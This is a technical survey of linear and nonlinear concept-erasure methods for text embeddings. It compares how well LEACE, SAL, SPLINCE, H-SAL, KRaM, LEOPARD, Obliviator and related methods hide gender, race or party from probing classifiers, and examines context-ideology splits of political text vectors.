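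They then tested BERT's vectors for the biographies after applying R-LACE. A direct log-linear probe for gender was at most 2 percent more accurate than always guessing the more common gender. But two log-linear models trained jointly to recover gender did so perfectly when the first chose among 4 to 8 classes. This is a worst case, because the first model's classes were unrelated to occupation. In their experiments with pairs of occupations, classifiers trained for the real task leaked much less. An employer who runs an ordinary occupation classifier may therefore learn little about gender, but a recipient who wants to recover it can do so with models that are linear at every step except the choice of class.

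### Why new data can leak

Developers have to estimate the means and covariances for LEACE from a sample, and the error can be large because each vector contains many numbers. Suppose a vector has 1,024 uncorrelated numbers with equal variance, and the means of two groups lie 2 standard deviations apart. A developer estimates the difference between the means from 1,000 texts, half from each group, and deletes that direction. The small errors in the 1,024 numbers combine to a length of about 2 standard deviations, as much as the true difference. The estimated direction is then about 45 degrees off, and deleting it leaves the means about 1.4 standard deviations apart. If the vectors are normally distributed within each group, the best linear attacker's AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.84. With 100,000 texts, the remaining distance would be about 0.2 standard deviations.

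*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) measured the effect in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, where deleting one known direction would have removed all the linear signal. When the eraser had to estimate the direction, independently trained probes still found much of it:

| Examples used to fit the eraser | AUROC after erasure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 |
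| 2,000 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 |

A version of LEACE showed the same trend on two real datasets. On one, AUROC fell from 0.876 with 100 fitting examples to 0.647 with 6,000. A developer who fits an eraser to a few hundred labelled speeches may therefore remove only a small part of even the linear signal.

More data help only if they come from the population the eraser will be used on. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that null-space projection assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. The same is true of LEACE, so an eraser fitted to Senate speeches with either method is not guaranteed to work on tweets.

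### Spectral removal and keeping the task label

P only has to cancel the covariance with the attribute, so several methods satisfy the equal-means theorem, and they differ in what else they change. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), decomposes the covariance matrix into directions ordered by how strongly they vary with the attribute, and deletes the strongest. *LEACE* proves that SAL achieves linear guardedness if it deletes every direction with nonzero covariance. With two groups, the only such direction is the line through their means.

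SAL uses no whitening and can do more damage than LEACE. Another experiment in *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69.

LEACE keeps the change small on average, but it does not consider which information the recipient needs. If party correlates with stance, the direction it removes will usually contain some stance too. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. Their method, SPLINCE, finds the smallest change that satisfies both

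P Σ_xa = 0 and P Σ_xy = Σ_xy

where Σ_xy contains the covariances between the vector and the task label. The first condition gives the same linear guardedness as LEACE, and the second keeps the linear relation to the task exactly as it was. The two conditions can conflict. If everyone votes with their party, stance and party have the same covariance with the vector up to sign, and no map can both delete it and keep it.

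Holstege and colleagues also prove a limit on the benefit of their own method, SPLINCE. A new linear classifier trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after SAL, LEACE or SPLINCE, as long as they delete the same directions. In the table of LEACE's small example, one map produces (x₁, 0) and the other (x₁, x₁), but a classifier can use only x₁ in either case. The choice of map matters when the recipient keeps an old classifier or trains a new one with regularisation.

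They tested the first case on Llama models, whose final layer they did not retrain. The models continued sentences about professions, and the researchers estimated how much the odds of "he" over "she" depend on a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and on a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". Each figure is the factor by which the odds change for one extra unit of the score, so 1 means no effect:

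| Erasure | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods nearly removed the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept the most factual information. But the factual effect still changed under SPLINCE, rising by half in Llama 2 7B and falling by almost a third in Llama 3 8B. Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when preserving the covariance works better than LEACE, and they report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, where it can distort the vectors too much.

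### Erasing without attribute labels

All these methods need to know the attribute of each author in the fitting data, which a company may not be allowed to collect. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (2023) relaxes this requirement with a version of SAL for cases where attribute records exist but nobody knows which text each belongs to. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, do without the attribute altogether. Their method, H-SAL, replaces it with the vector h of a text in which the author describes themselves, and computes

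Ω = (1/n) Σ xᵢ hᵢᵀ

It then deletes the 50 directions of x that vary most strongly with h. One run can reduce several kinds of bias, because a profile may hint at someone's country, job and standing.

Shao and colleagues tested H-SAL on predicting whether answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, would get high scores from other users. No user appeared in both training and test data. The figures are gaps in true positive rates between groups, in percentage points, averaged over three language models:

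| Community and attribute | No erasure | 50 random directions | SAL with labels | H-SAL without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, country | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Stack Overflow, reputation | 8.6 | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| English, country | 10.1 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| English, engagement | 9.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

H-SAL often matched or beat SAL, even though SAL had the labels. But H-SAL deleted more directions and usually lost more accuracy, so the comparison is not quite even. With country as the protected attribute on Stack Overflow, accuracy fell from 67.4 to 66.8 percent with SAL and to 65.1 percent with H-SAL. The gaps also describe decisions, which Shen and colleagues found can become fairer while the vectors leak as much as before.

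H-SAL has no counterpart to the equal-means theorem. It assumes that the parts of a text that vary with the attribute also vary with the profile, and Shao and colleagues give counterexamples in which correlations do not carry over in this way. They do prove a lower bound on the correlation between text and attribute. In the simplest case, where the relevant directions in the profile coincide, and with ρ₂ for the strongest correlation between text and profile and ρ₃ for that between profile and attribute, the bound is

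ρ₁ ≥ max{0, ρ₂ρ₃ − √((1 − ρ₂²)(1 − ρ₃²))}

If both correlations are 0.9, the text must correlate with the attribute at 0.62 or higher, but if both are 0.7, the lower bound is zero. Even a high value describes the vectors before erasure and does not limit how much signal remains afterwards. If users' answers reveal their gender and their profiles do not, nothing makes H-SAL delete the directions that carry gender.

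## Nonlinear erasure and what attackers still recover

LEACE gives all groups the same mean vector but leaves other differences that nonlinear attackers can use. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, ran it on about 22,000 word vectors from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. A neural network could still tell male-biased from female-biased words with 96.3 percent accuracy. Nonlinear erasers try to make the groups' entire distributions overlap. They have often reduced attackers' performance to near chance, but in several cases a different attacker then recovered much more.

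### Spreading out each group

FaRM, from 2022, and its successor KRaM train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each group until the groups mix. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, introduced KRaM. They measure spread by the number of bits needed to store the vectors to within an error ε. For n vectors of d numbers each, stacked as the rows of a matrix Z, this is

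R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZZᵀ)

A second version, R(Z | K), multiplies each entry of ZZᵀ by 1 if the two vectors belong to the same group and by 0 otherwise. KRaM maximises

R(Z | K) − λ |R(Z) − b|

where b is the number of bits for the original vectors. The first term grows as the members of each group move apart. Without the second term, the groups could expand into separate regions, and a curved boundary would still divide them. Holding the total size fixed pushes them into the same space.

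This objective does not guarantee erasure even at its optimum. With two groups, its value depends on each group only through the average products of pairs of coordinates. For example, group A's vectors could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with group B's four vectors halfway between them on the same circle. Both groups have the same average products and are as spread out as vectors of length 1 can be, so the first term is at its maximum. If the original vectors were equally spread out, the penalty is zero and the objective is at its optimum, even though a vector's position on the circle always reveals its group.

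### Matching distributions and deleting components

Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, compares the distributions directly. It projects the vectors onto the r dimensions that minimise the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups. The square of this discrepancy is the average similarity of two vectors from group A, plus the same average for group B, minus twice the average similarity between a vector from A and a vector from B. If similarity is exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), the discrepancy is zero only when the distributions coincide. In the example with the circle, projecting onto a line at 22.5 degrees gives both groups the same four values but removes one of the two dimensions. Real vectors may require removing many more. A "cascaded" version of LEOPARD applies LEACE first and keeps more dimensions for the same leakage.

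Jourdan and colleagues also delete parts of the vectors. Their method, TaCo, breaks the vectors down into a small number of components, for example by principal component analysis, and trains a neural network to predict gender. It then varies each component to see how strongly the predictions of gender and occupation respond, and deletes the components that matter most for gender relative to occupation. This destroys only information found nowhere else in the vector, although Jourdan and colleagues argue that it destroys the information so that no model can access it. The ranking also depends on one network, and another network may still be able to predict gender from a component that the first hardly used.

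MANCE (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, July 2026) uses a neural probe to decide how to move each vector. A step that makes the probe less accurate may also move the vector far from anything a real text would produce and damage other information. To limit this, MANCE finds the vector's nearest neighbours among the original vectors and keeps only the part of the step along the directions in which they vary most. It also limits the step to a fraction of the average distance to the neighbours, and retrains the probe every eight rounds. An extended version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the largest differences between the groups' covariances. In tests on 13 language models and on image vectors, Avitan and colleagues report less leakage than with the strongest earlier method, Obliviator, under the same limit on damage to other attributes. But MANCE removes what its probes detect, so it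 gives no guarantee against other attackers.

### Obliviator's two steps

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, minimise a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For n texts, let the matrix K_z contain the similarity of every pair of erased vectors and K_s the similarity of every pair of attribute labels. The estimate is

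HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K_z H K_s H)

where the matrix H subtracts averages. The value is high if texts with similar vectors tend to have the same attribute. For suitable similarity functions, such as the one in LEOPARD, the population value is zero exactly when the vectors and the attribute are independent.

Obliviator works in rounds of two steps. In the first, it trains a small neural network to minimise

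(1/n²) trace(K_z H (K_s − τ_x K_x − τ_i K_i − τ_y K_y) H)

K_x describes the original vectors, K_i the vectors that enter this round and K_y the task labels. Each τ is a weight. The network therefore reduces dependence on the attribute while increasing dependence on the other three. Developers without task labels can use an unsupervised version that leaves out K_y.

In the second step, Obliviator finds functions of the network's output that correlate strongly with the original vectors, the round's input and the task labels, but not with the attribute. The values of these functions become the next round's input. This makes useful information more prominent, so the next network is less likely to discard it. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without these rounds, leakage stopped falling before it reached chance level.

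### An encoder-decoder with the attribute as an input

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a simpler objective. An encoder e turns the original vector x into an erased vector e(x), and a decoder d reconstructs x from the erased vector and the attribute c. Because the decoder receives c separately, the erased vector doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises

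(1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − d(e(xᵢ), cᵢ)‖² + λ HSIC(e(X), C)

The first term penalises lost information and the second penalises dependence on the attribute. No task labels appear in either.

The accompanying theorem assumes that the attribute C and some other content U together determine the vector X, that both can be worked out from X, and that they are independent of each other. Let Z = e(X). If Z is independent of C, then

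I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

where I is mutual information and H is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has the variables after the bar. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero. Z then carries as much information about X as any deterministic representation independent of C can. Independence alone hides the attribute, and reconstruction ensures that nothing else gets lost.

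However, someone who receives only Z may not be able to use all of this information. In the earlier example, a digit is 1 for qualified men and unqualified women and 0 for everyone else, and half of each gender is qualified. The digit is independent of gender. Anyone who has it and knows a person's gender can work out whether that person is qualified, so reconstruction is perfect. Without the gender, the digit doesn't help predict qualification. Simai and colleagues exclude this case only in a further theorem, about converting vectors from one group to another. There they assume that any rearrangement of U's values changes their frequencies, but here swapping "qualified" and "unqualified" leaves the frequencies unchanged.

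The assumption that U and C are independent is also doubtful for real text. In biographies, for example, occupation is related to gender. Simai and colleagues simulated violations of this assumption, using three numbers as content and making one of them increasingly dependent on the attribute. The attacker's predictions of the attribute stayed at chance throughout. The dependent number became harder to recover, while the other two remained almost perfectly recoverable.

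### What training delivers

Neither guarantee carries over to a trained eraser. Both objectives are sums of goals that can conflict, so even their exact minimum may leave some dependence on the attribute. Obliviator's supervised version, for example, gives the task labels a weight of 4 and the attribute a weight of 1. If occupation and gender are related, such a loss can be lower when some gender information remains. Training may also fail to reach the minimum, and it relies on sample estimates. To save memory, both methods replace the similarity function with a finite number of random features, and two different distributions can match on all of these features.

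Simai and colleagues state that their theorems describe representations that meet the conditions but do not show that training will produce such representations. Akbari and colleagues call a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure an open problem. The evidence that these methods work on real vectors therefore comes from attacks.

### Leakage and utility on shared tests

Saillenfest and Lemberger compared several erasers using the same attacker. To measure utility on GloVe, they took the nearest half of the vocabulary as each word's neighbours and calculated the share that remained neighbours after erasure. Random vectors would score 0.50. They also measured utility by the rank correlation with human ratings of word similarity.

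| Eraser | Attacker's accuracy on gender (%) | Neighbours kept | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 96.3 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| FaRM | 52.7 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD, cascaded, 125 dimensions | 51.8 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

FaRM and KRaM hid gender from this attacker but destroyed most of the neighbour structure. LEOPARD kept more of that structure and leaked slightly less, although it deleted 175 of the 300 dimensions. The test assigns each word a gender based on its vector's position along a gender direction, so the labels describe vectors, not people.

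The other two tests used BERT's vectors of the biographies and DeepMoji vectors of tweets, with dialect standing in for race. All figures are accuracies in percent:

| Eraser | Gender, biographies | Occupation, biographies | Race, tweets | Sentiment, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| LEACE | 98.6 | 79.8 | 84.5 | 75.7 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
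| LEOPARD, cascaded | 55.9 | 65.5 | 57.2 | 70.2 |

Guessing would be right 53.5 percent of the time for gender and 50 percent for race. FaRM and KRaM lost only 2 points on sentiment when they removed most of the race signal, but they lost 24 to 29 points on occupation when they removed gender. The difference is plausible because Saillenfest and Lemberger used tweets balanced for race and sentiment, while many occupations lean towards one gender. LEOPARD did better than both on the biographies, where it kept 150 of 768 dimensions, and worse on the tweets, where it kept only 15 of 300.

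These tests were not very demanding because the attacker trained only briefly. On GloVe, it made at most 20 passes through about 10,800 training words in batches of 512, or roughly 440 weight updates. This was enough to predict gender from the original vectors, but an eraser can leave a pattern that takes longer to learn.

Saillenfest and Lemberger also report code lengths, the measure that Voita and Titov proposed, and treat longer codes as better erasure. These figures are hard to interpret. For the biographies, they computed the code length for the genders of 100,000 people, which would take about 100 kilobits to send without any vectors. After a LEOPARD projection onto 400 dimensions, the code was 119 kilobits long, although an attacker still predicted gender correctly 91.6 percent of the time. A probe can produce such a long code by being very confident when it is wrong.

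### The cost of removing the last traces

A single pair of figures does not show how utility falls as leakage does. Akbari and colleagues therefore measured both after every round of Obliviator. In one experiment, they removed race from DeepMoji's vectors without using sentiment labels, and varied the share of happy tweets in African American English, with the opposite share among sad ones. The table gives accuracy on sentiment, in percent, at different levels of leakage:

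| Attacker's accuracy on race | 50% share | 60% share | 70% share | 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 75% | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

When race and sentiment were unrelated, lowering leakage to 55 percent reduced sentiment accuracy by less than 1 point. At an 80 percent share, it reduced accuracy by almost 15 points, mostly in the last two steps. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to skewed samples giving a biased estimate of the true dependence. A more direct explanation is that sentiment helps predict race in skewed data, so an eraser that removes race must also remove some sentiment. Party is usually related to stance and topic, so the columns on the right are probably a better guide to political text than the first.

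Erasure harms task performance less when it uses task labels. On BERT's vectors of tweets, the supervised version of Obliviator removed race with minimal loss on the sentiment and mention tasks, while the unsupervised version lost noticeably more. On the biographies, labels helped most towards the end of erasure, when the remaining gender information was most entangled with occupation. Erasure is also slowest towards the end. A full run on BERT's vectors without task labels took about eight minutes, two thirds of which was spent reducing the attacker's accuracy from 60 percent to chance.

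The results also depend on the language model. Akbari and colleagues found similar curves for BERT and GPT-2, and better ones for Llama 3.2 1B. With task labels, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters showed only a mild loss. They conclude that more capable models separate gender from occupation better. Four models are weak evidence for this, and the two that did better also have much longer vectors, with 2,048 and 4,096 numbers compared with 768.

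Simai and colleagues ran Obliviator again and compared it with their encoder-decoder at similar levels of leakage. The figures are approximate accuracies in percent, and the ranges cover Obliviator's supervised and unsupervised versions:

| Language model | Attacker on gender | Occupation, Obliviator | Occupation, encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 56–61 | 74 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 56–65 | 70 |
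| Llama 3.2 1B | 63 | 66–74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57 | 50–70 | 76 |

For DeepSeek, occupation accuracy was about 85 percent before erasure. In these runs, even the better version of Obliviator lost about 15 points, a substantial loss. The encoder-decoder lost about 9 points without using occupation labels. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each method, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

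Erasure can also remove a lot of other information while accuracy on one task stays high. At one stage of Obliviator's run on a BERT model fine-tuned for occupation, gender accuracy was about 60 percent and occupation accuracy about 85 percent, but each biography's vector had shrunk to three numbers. Such a vector may suit a recruiter who only needs the occupation, but it would be of little use for searching or comparing texts.

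### Near-chance results under new attackers

Akbari and colleagues attacked the older methods with more varied classifiers. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers from three starting points and seven versions of a support vector machine, which compares each new vector with training examples, and reported the highest accuracy of the ten. With vectors from an unmodified BERT, even the best older method let attackers predict gender from biographies with accuracy 8 points above guessing, and race in the two tweet tasks with accuracy 9 and 12 points above. The gaps were 12 to 14 points when BERT had been fine-tuned for the task. FaRM and KRaM were among the methods tested, and their near-chance results did not hold up. The papers used different training setups, so the choice of attackers may not explain the whole difference.

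In the same paper, Akbari and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers to remove gender from the biographies in a single step. Their neural attackers did no better than guessing on its output, but a support vector machine was right about 80 percent of the time. When they compressed the vectors to fewer dimensions and retrained the neural attackers, these did about as well as the support vector machine. The uncompressed vectors therefore still contained gender information that the neural attackers had failed to learn to use.

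Obliviator's own results have held up better so far. Random forests and a network with five hidden layers recovered no more information than the original attackers did, and by the end of erasure the network could hardly fit its training data. Simai and colleagues also found that a five-layer network performed close to chance on BERT's vectors.

Simai and colleagues tried three more kinds of attacker on their own encoder-decoder, again using BERT's vectors. The figures are accuracies in percent:

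| Attacker | Gender, biographies | Race, mention task | Race, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger group | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Network with four layers | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Support vector machine | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

On the mention task, the simplest attacker, which looks up the most similar training tweets, did best, with 57.3 percent accuracy. That is about 7 points above chance, compared with about 3 for the neural network. Because the two groups are equally large, this accuracy means that some yes-or-no classifier could still answer yes about 15 percentage points more often for one group than for the other, apart from sampling error.

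On the sentiment task, all three attackers scored within about 1 point of always guessing the larger group. But accuracy can miss leakage when one group is larger, and Simai and colleagues also tested for independence directly. They computed the HSIC on tweets held out from training, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to see how large it would be by chance. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size. If the vectors were independent of race, about one sample in 20 should fail the test:

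| Tweets per sample | Samples that failed, mention task | Samples that failed, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The original BERT vectors failed every time, even with 1,000 tweets, so the encoder-decoder removed most of the dependence. But the results for 5,000 tweets would be very unlikely if none remained. The theorem's condition does not hold for these vectors, and a test on 1,000 tweets would not have revealed this.

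## Splitting political text into context and ideology

Another approach splits the vector for a political text into two parts, one for the subject and one for the side the author takes. If the split were perfect, someone who needed only the subject could use the first part, which would carry no party signal. But researchers developed these methods to measure ideology, not to hide it, and have tested the subject part much less than the ideological part.

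### A context vector plus a position vector

Chen, Walker and Saligrama (2023), in *Filtering Context Mitigates Scarcity and Selection Bias in Political Ideology Prediction*, wanted to predict ideology from very few labels. Most people don't state their politics online, and those who do tend to hold strong views, so a classifier trained on them does poorly on moderates. Differences in subject also make it harder to find the ideological signal. Chen and colleagues therefore model a document's vector x as

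x = c(θ) + f(θ, z) + ε

θ describes the mixture of themes, such as guns or taxes, and z describes the author's ideology. The context vector c is meant to hold the neutral subject matter, and the position vector f the ideological part. f depends on θ as well as z because liberals and conservatives differ on guns in different ways than they do on taxes. The last term, ε, is noise. The version published at a conference in July 2023, *Ideology Prediction from Scarce and Biased Supervision*, is subtitled "Learn to Disregard the 'What' and Focus on the 'How'!" The "what" is the context, which the model sets aside to predict ideology from the rest.

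The equation alone does not determine the split. Suppose all speeches are about guns, every Democratic speech has the vector (2, 1), and every Republican speech has the vector (2, −1). The context could be (2, 0), with positions of (0, 1) and (0, −1). It could also be (2, 1), which makes Democratic speeches neutral and gives Republican speeches the position (0, −2). Both splits add up to the same document vectors. If the context may vary between speeches, it could even be each speech's whole vector, which gives every speech a position of zero.

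Chen and colleagues narrowed down the possibilities by starting from words they considered neutral. They chose 67 themes and asked experts for five to ten neutral words on each, such as "firearms" and "guns". They expanded each list to 100 words by adding words with nearby vectors, then removed words that were irrelevant, rare or clearly partisan, such as "Obamacare" from the healthcare list. Each theme's starting vector was the average of the remaining words' vectors. They used fixed GloVe word vectors and represented each document as the average of its words' vectors.

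A neural network then takes the document vector as input and outputs 68 weights, one for each theme and one for "other". The context vector is the weighted sum of the theme vectors, c = Tθ, where the columns of T are the theme vectors. This vector lies in a space of at most 68 dimensions, so it can't simply copy the 300-dimensional document vector. Training can adjust both the weights and the theme vectors, but a penalty keeps them close to their starting values.

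A second network compresses the document vector into z, which has 50 numbers, and a third computes the position vector from z and the theme weights. The reconstruction loss penalises the squared distance between x and c + f, which trains the two parts to add up to the document vector. Another loss term pushes the values of z towards a distribution with two peaks, because American politics has two main camps. A classifier also predicts party from z, and its errors on the labelled documents add to the loss. Without labels, the two peaks merged into one, but labelling 5 to 8 percent of the documents was enough to prevent this.

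Unlike adversarial training, this loss does not penalise party information in the context vector. The context vector's neutrality depends on the choice of seed words, the small number of themes and the penalty for moving away from the starting point.

### Predicting party from few labels

The main experiment used 220,000 speeches from Congress between 2009 and 2020, with the speaker's party as the label. To imitate biased data, Chen and colleagues kept labels only for the members with the most extreme voting records. They also removed the context branch to see how much it contributed. The figures are accuracies in percent:

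| Labels used in training | Full model | Without the context branch |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, chosen at random | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 89.8 | 86.7 |
| 5%, from the most extreme members | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| About 8%, from a few themes, tested on 60 others | 86.1 | 81.6 |

The context branch made no difference when labels were plentiful, but helped when they were scarce. The third row of an appendix table gives only 77.3 percent for the full model. This is probably a copying error, because the last four figures in that row are the model's results on a different dataset, shifted by one column.

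Chen and colleagues trained the model on 8 percent of the labels, again from the most extreme members, and then averaged its scores for each member of Congress. These averages matched the DW-NOMINATE scores, which come from votes and not speeches, with an R² of about 0.9. The best earlier method they tried reached about 0.3.

The model was less accurate on the moderates who motivated the work. The other dataset contained 60,000 posts from an online forum about gun control, whose users had described their own ideology. With labels for 5 percent of the posts, nearly all from users with strong views, the model correctly classified 81.9 percent of the extreme users but only 56.5 percent of those who leaned slightly to one side.

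These predictive results are mainly of historical interest, because GloVe dates from 2014 and developers can now ask a large language model to classify a text directly. Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) did this for news articles and YouTube videos, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, and got significantly better results than with traditional supervised methods. The idea of a neutral context vector is still relevant to anyone who wants to remove political signal, provided the vector really is neutral.

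### Neutral words and a near-right angle

Chen and colleagues tested neutrality in two ways. In the first, 476 Americans rated words and phrases on a scale from −1 for very liberal to 1 for very conservative. Some were among the ten words nearest to the context vectors of divisive themes, and others were partisan phrases from news media, such as "law-abiding citizens" and "mass-shooting" for guns. Words near the context vectors averaged 0.056, compared with 0.323 for the conservative phrases and −0.341 for the liberal ones.

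This result was likely from the start, because the theme vectors began as averages of neutral words and training penalized moving them. The words rated for the gun theme were "firearms", "gun", "guns", "shooting" and "weapon", two of which were among the experts' seed words. The ratings of words near each theme do suggest that training did not pull the theme vectors towards partisan language. But an attacker would look for differences between the context vectors of Democratic and Republican speeches, and those can exist even if every word near a theme is neutral.

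The second test measured the angle between the context vectors and what Chen and colleagues call the polarization axis. For each divisive theme, they computed this axis by subtracting the average position vector of Republican speeches from that of Democratic speeches. The angle averaged about 84 degrees, close to a right angle.

Two random directions in 300 dimensions are within about 6.5 degrees of perpendicular 95 percent of the time, so a near-right angle is easy to get by chance. The axis also comes from the position vectors, so the test cannot detect a party difference that exists only in the context vectors. Even context vectors at exactly 90 degrees to the axis could differ between the parties along any of the other 299 dimensions.

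### Topic choice as a leak

The parties may also differ in how often they talk about each theme. Suppose that speeches have one of three themes and that a vector has four numbers. The first three record the theme, and the fourth is 1 for a Democratic position and −1 for a Republican one. The context vector keeps the first three numbers and sets the fourth to zero:

| Theme | Context vector | Share of Democratic speeches | Share of Republican speeches |
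|---|---|---|---|
| Health | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 50% | 20% |
| Taxes | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 30% | 30% |
| Military | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 20% | 50% |

This split would pass both of Chen and colleagues' tests. The words nearest the context vectors could be "hospital", "revenue" and "navy", and every context vector is at exactly 90 degrees to the polarization axis. But the total variation distance between the parties is 0.3, so the best attacker, which predicts Democrat for speeches about health and Republican for speeches about the military, has a balanced accuracy of 65 percent. As with posts by one author, combining several speeches by the same member would raise the accuracy.

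The model's own assumptions allow this leak. Chen and colleagues assume that, once the theme is known, ideology has no further effect on the context vector. The distribution of context vectors for people with ideology z is then

p(c | z) = Σ p(c | θ) p(θ | z)

where the sum runs over the themes. The first factor does not involve ideology, but the second is the frequency with which people of that ideology choose each theme. The context vectors are independent of ideology only if the themes are too, apart from special cases in which the differences cancel out.

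A linear eraser could remove the leak in the example, but it would also remove the distinction between health and military speeches. The mean context vectors of the two parties differ by 0.3 times (1, 0, −1, 0), which is also the direction from military speeches to health speeches. Any linear map that makes the two means equal must therefore give health and military speeches the same vector. Both parties then have 70 percent of their speeches at that shared vector and 30 percent at the vector for taxes, so the party signal is gone.

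There may be a second leak within each theme, because the network computes the theme weights from the entire document vector, including partisan words. A speech that mentions self-defense may get more weight on crime, and one that mentions a school massacre may get more on children, although both are about gun control. Restricting the context to 68 dimensions does not prevent this, since one dimension is enough to hold a party label. The assumption that ideology has no further effect once θ is known doesn't prevent it either. In the trained model, c is always T times the estimated weights, so the assumption holds automatically even if the weights reveal the party.

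In the preprint and its appendix, Chen and colleagues do not report training an attacker to predict party from the context vectors, or how often each party speaks on each theme. It is therefore unknown how much either the vectors or the choice of theme reveals about party. To measure both, an auditor could train one attacker on the context vectors and another on theme labels assigned by human readers, then test them on members of Congress whose speeches appear in neither training set. The second attacker's accuracy would show how much the choice of theme reveals. If the first did clearly better, the context vectors would probably contain party information beyond the theme.

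It is also unclear whether the split would work with modern encoders. Chen and colleagues used their full model only with GloVe, because a transformer's vector for a word depends on the text around it, so a neutral word may not have a neutral vector. In *Detecting Polarized Topics Using Partisanship-aware Contextualized Topic Embeddings*, He, Mokhberian and colleagues (2021) use this dependence to measure polarization. They fine-tune BERT to tell liberal from conservative news, average its vectors for ordinary topic words such as "police" and "protest" separately for each outlet, and treat the distance between two outlets' averages as the degree of polarization on that topic.

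### What remains outside an ideological subspace

In *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2022) looked for a small set of dimensions, the ideological subspace, that contains all the information about ideological framing and nothing else. Everything outside this subspace should then be irrelevant to ideology, and they tested what it still predicts.

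They used comments posted to political forums on Reddit between 2013 and 2019. For each forum and each of 1,000 political concepts, such as "abortion" or "social security", they averaged BERT's vectors for the concept over the forum's comments. To find the subspace without ideology labels, they linked forums that shared many users, assuming that such forums tend to have similar politics.

Hofmann and colleagues then trained a network to predict these links from the vectors. The network first rotated the 768-dimensional space, which loses no information, and a penalty reduced the number of rotated dimensions it used. It kept between 6 and 19 dimensions, depending on the year, and these predicted the links almost as well as the full vectors (average AUROC of 0.692 compared with 0.698).

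Next, Hofmann and colleagues trained logistic regressions to tell whether a concept's vector came from a socialist or a conservative forum. They did this with the complete vector, with the ideological subspace and with the remainder. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The accuracies in percent were:

| Part of the vector | 2013 | 2016 | 2019 | Average, 2013–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
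| Complete vector | 88.7 | 79.2 | 83.8 | 82.9 |
| Ideological subspace | 94.6 | 90.4 | 62.1 | 82.3 |
| Remainder | 70.0 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 75.5 |

The remainder was far from neutral. It separated the two forums with an average accuracy of 75.5 percent, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.5 between them, apart from sampling error. In 2019, it separated them as well as the full vector did, so deleting the subspace would not have made them harder to tell apart. A nonlinear attacker might have been more accurate.

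Some of this signal may have little to do with ideology. Each side's text came from a single forum, and a classifier could have learned that forum's jargon or favourite subjects, as Baly and colleagues' classifiers learned to recognise news outlets. Hofmann and colleagues found similar results with other pairs of left-wing and right-wing forums, but those forums could have had their own jargon too. Whether the classifier used ideology or a forum's jargon and subjects makes no difference to someone who wants to hide a text's origin.

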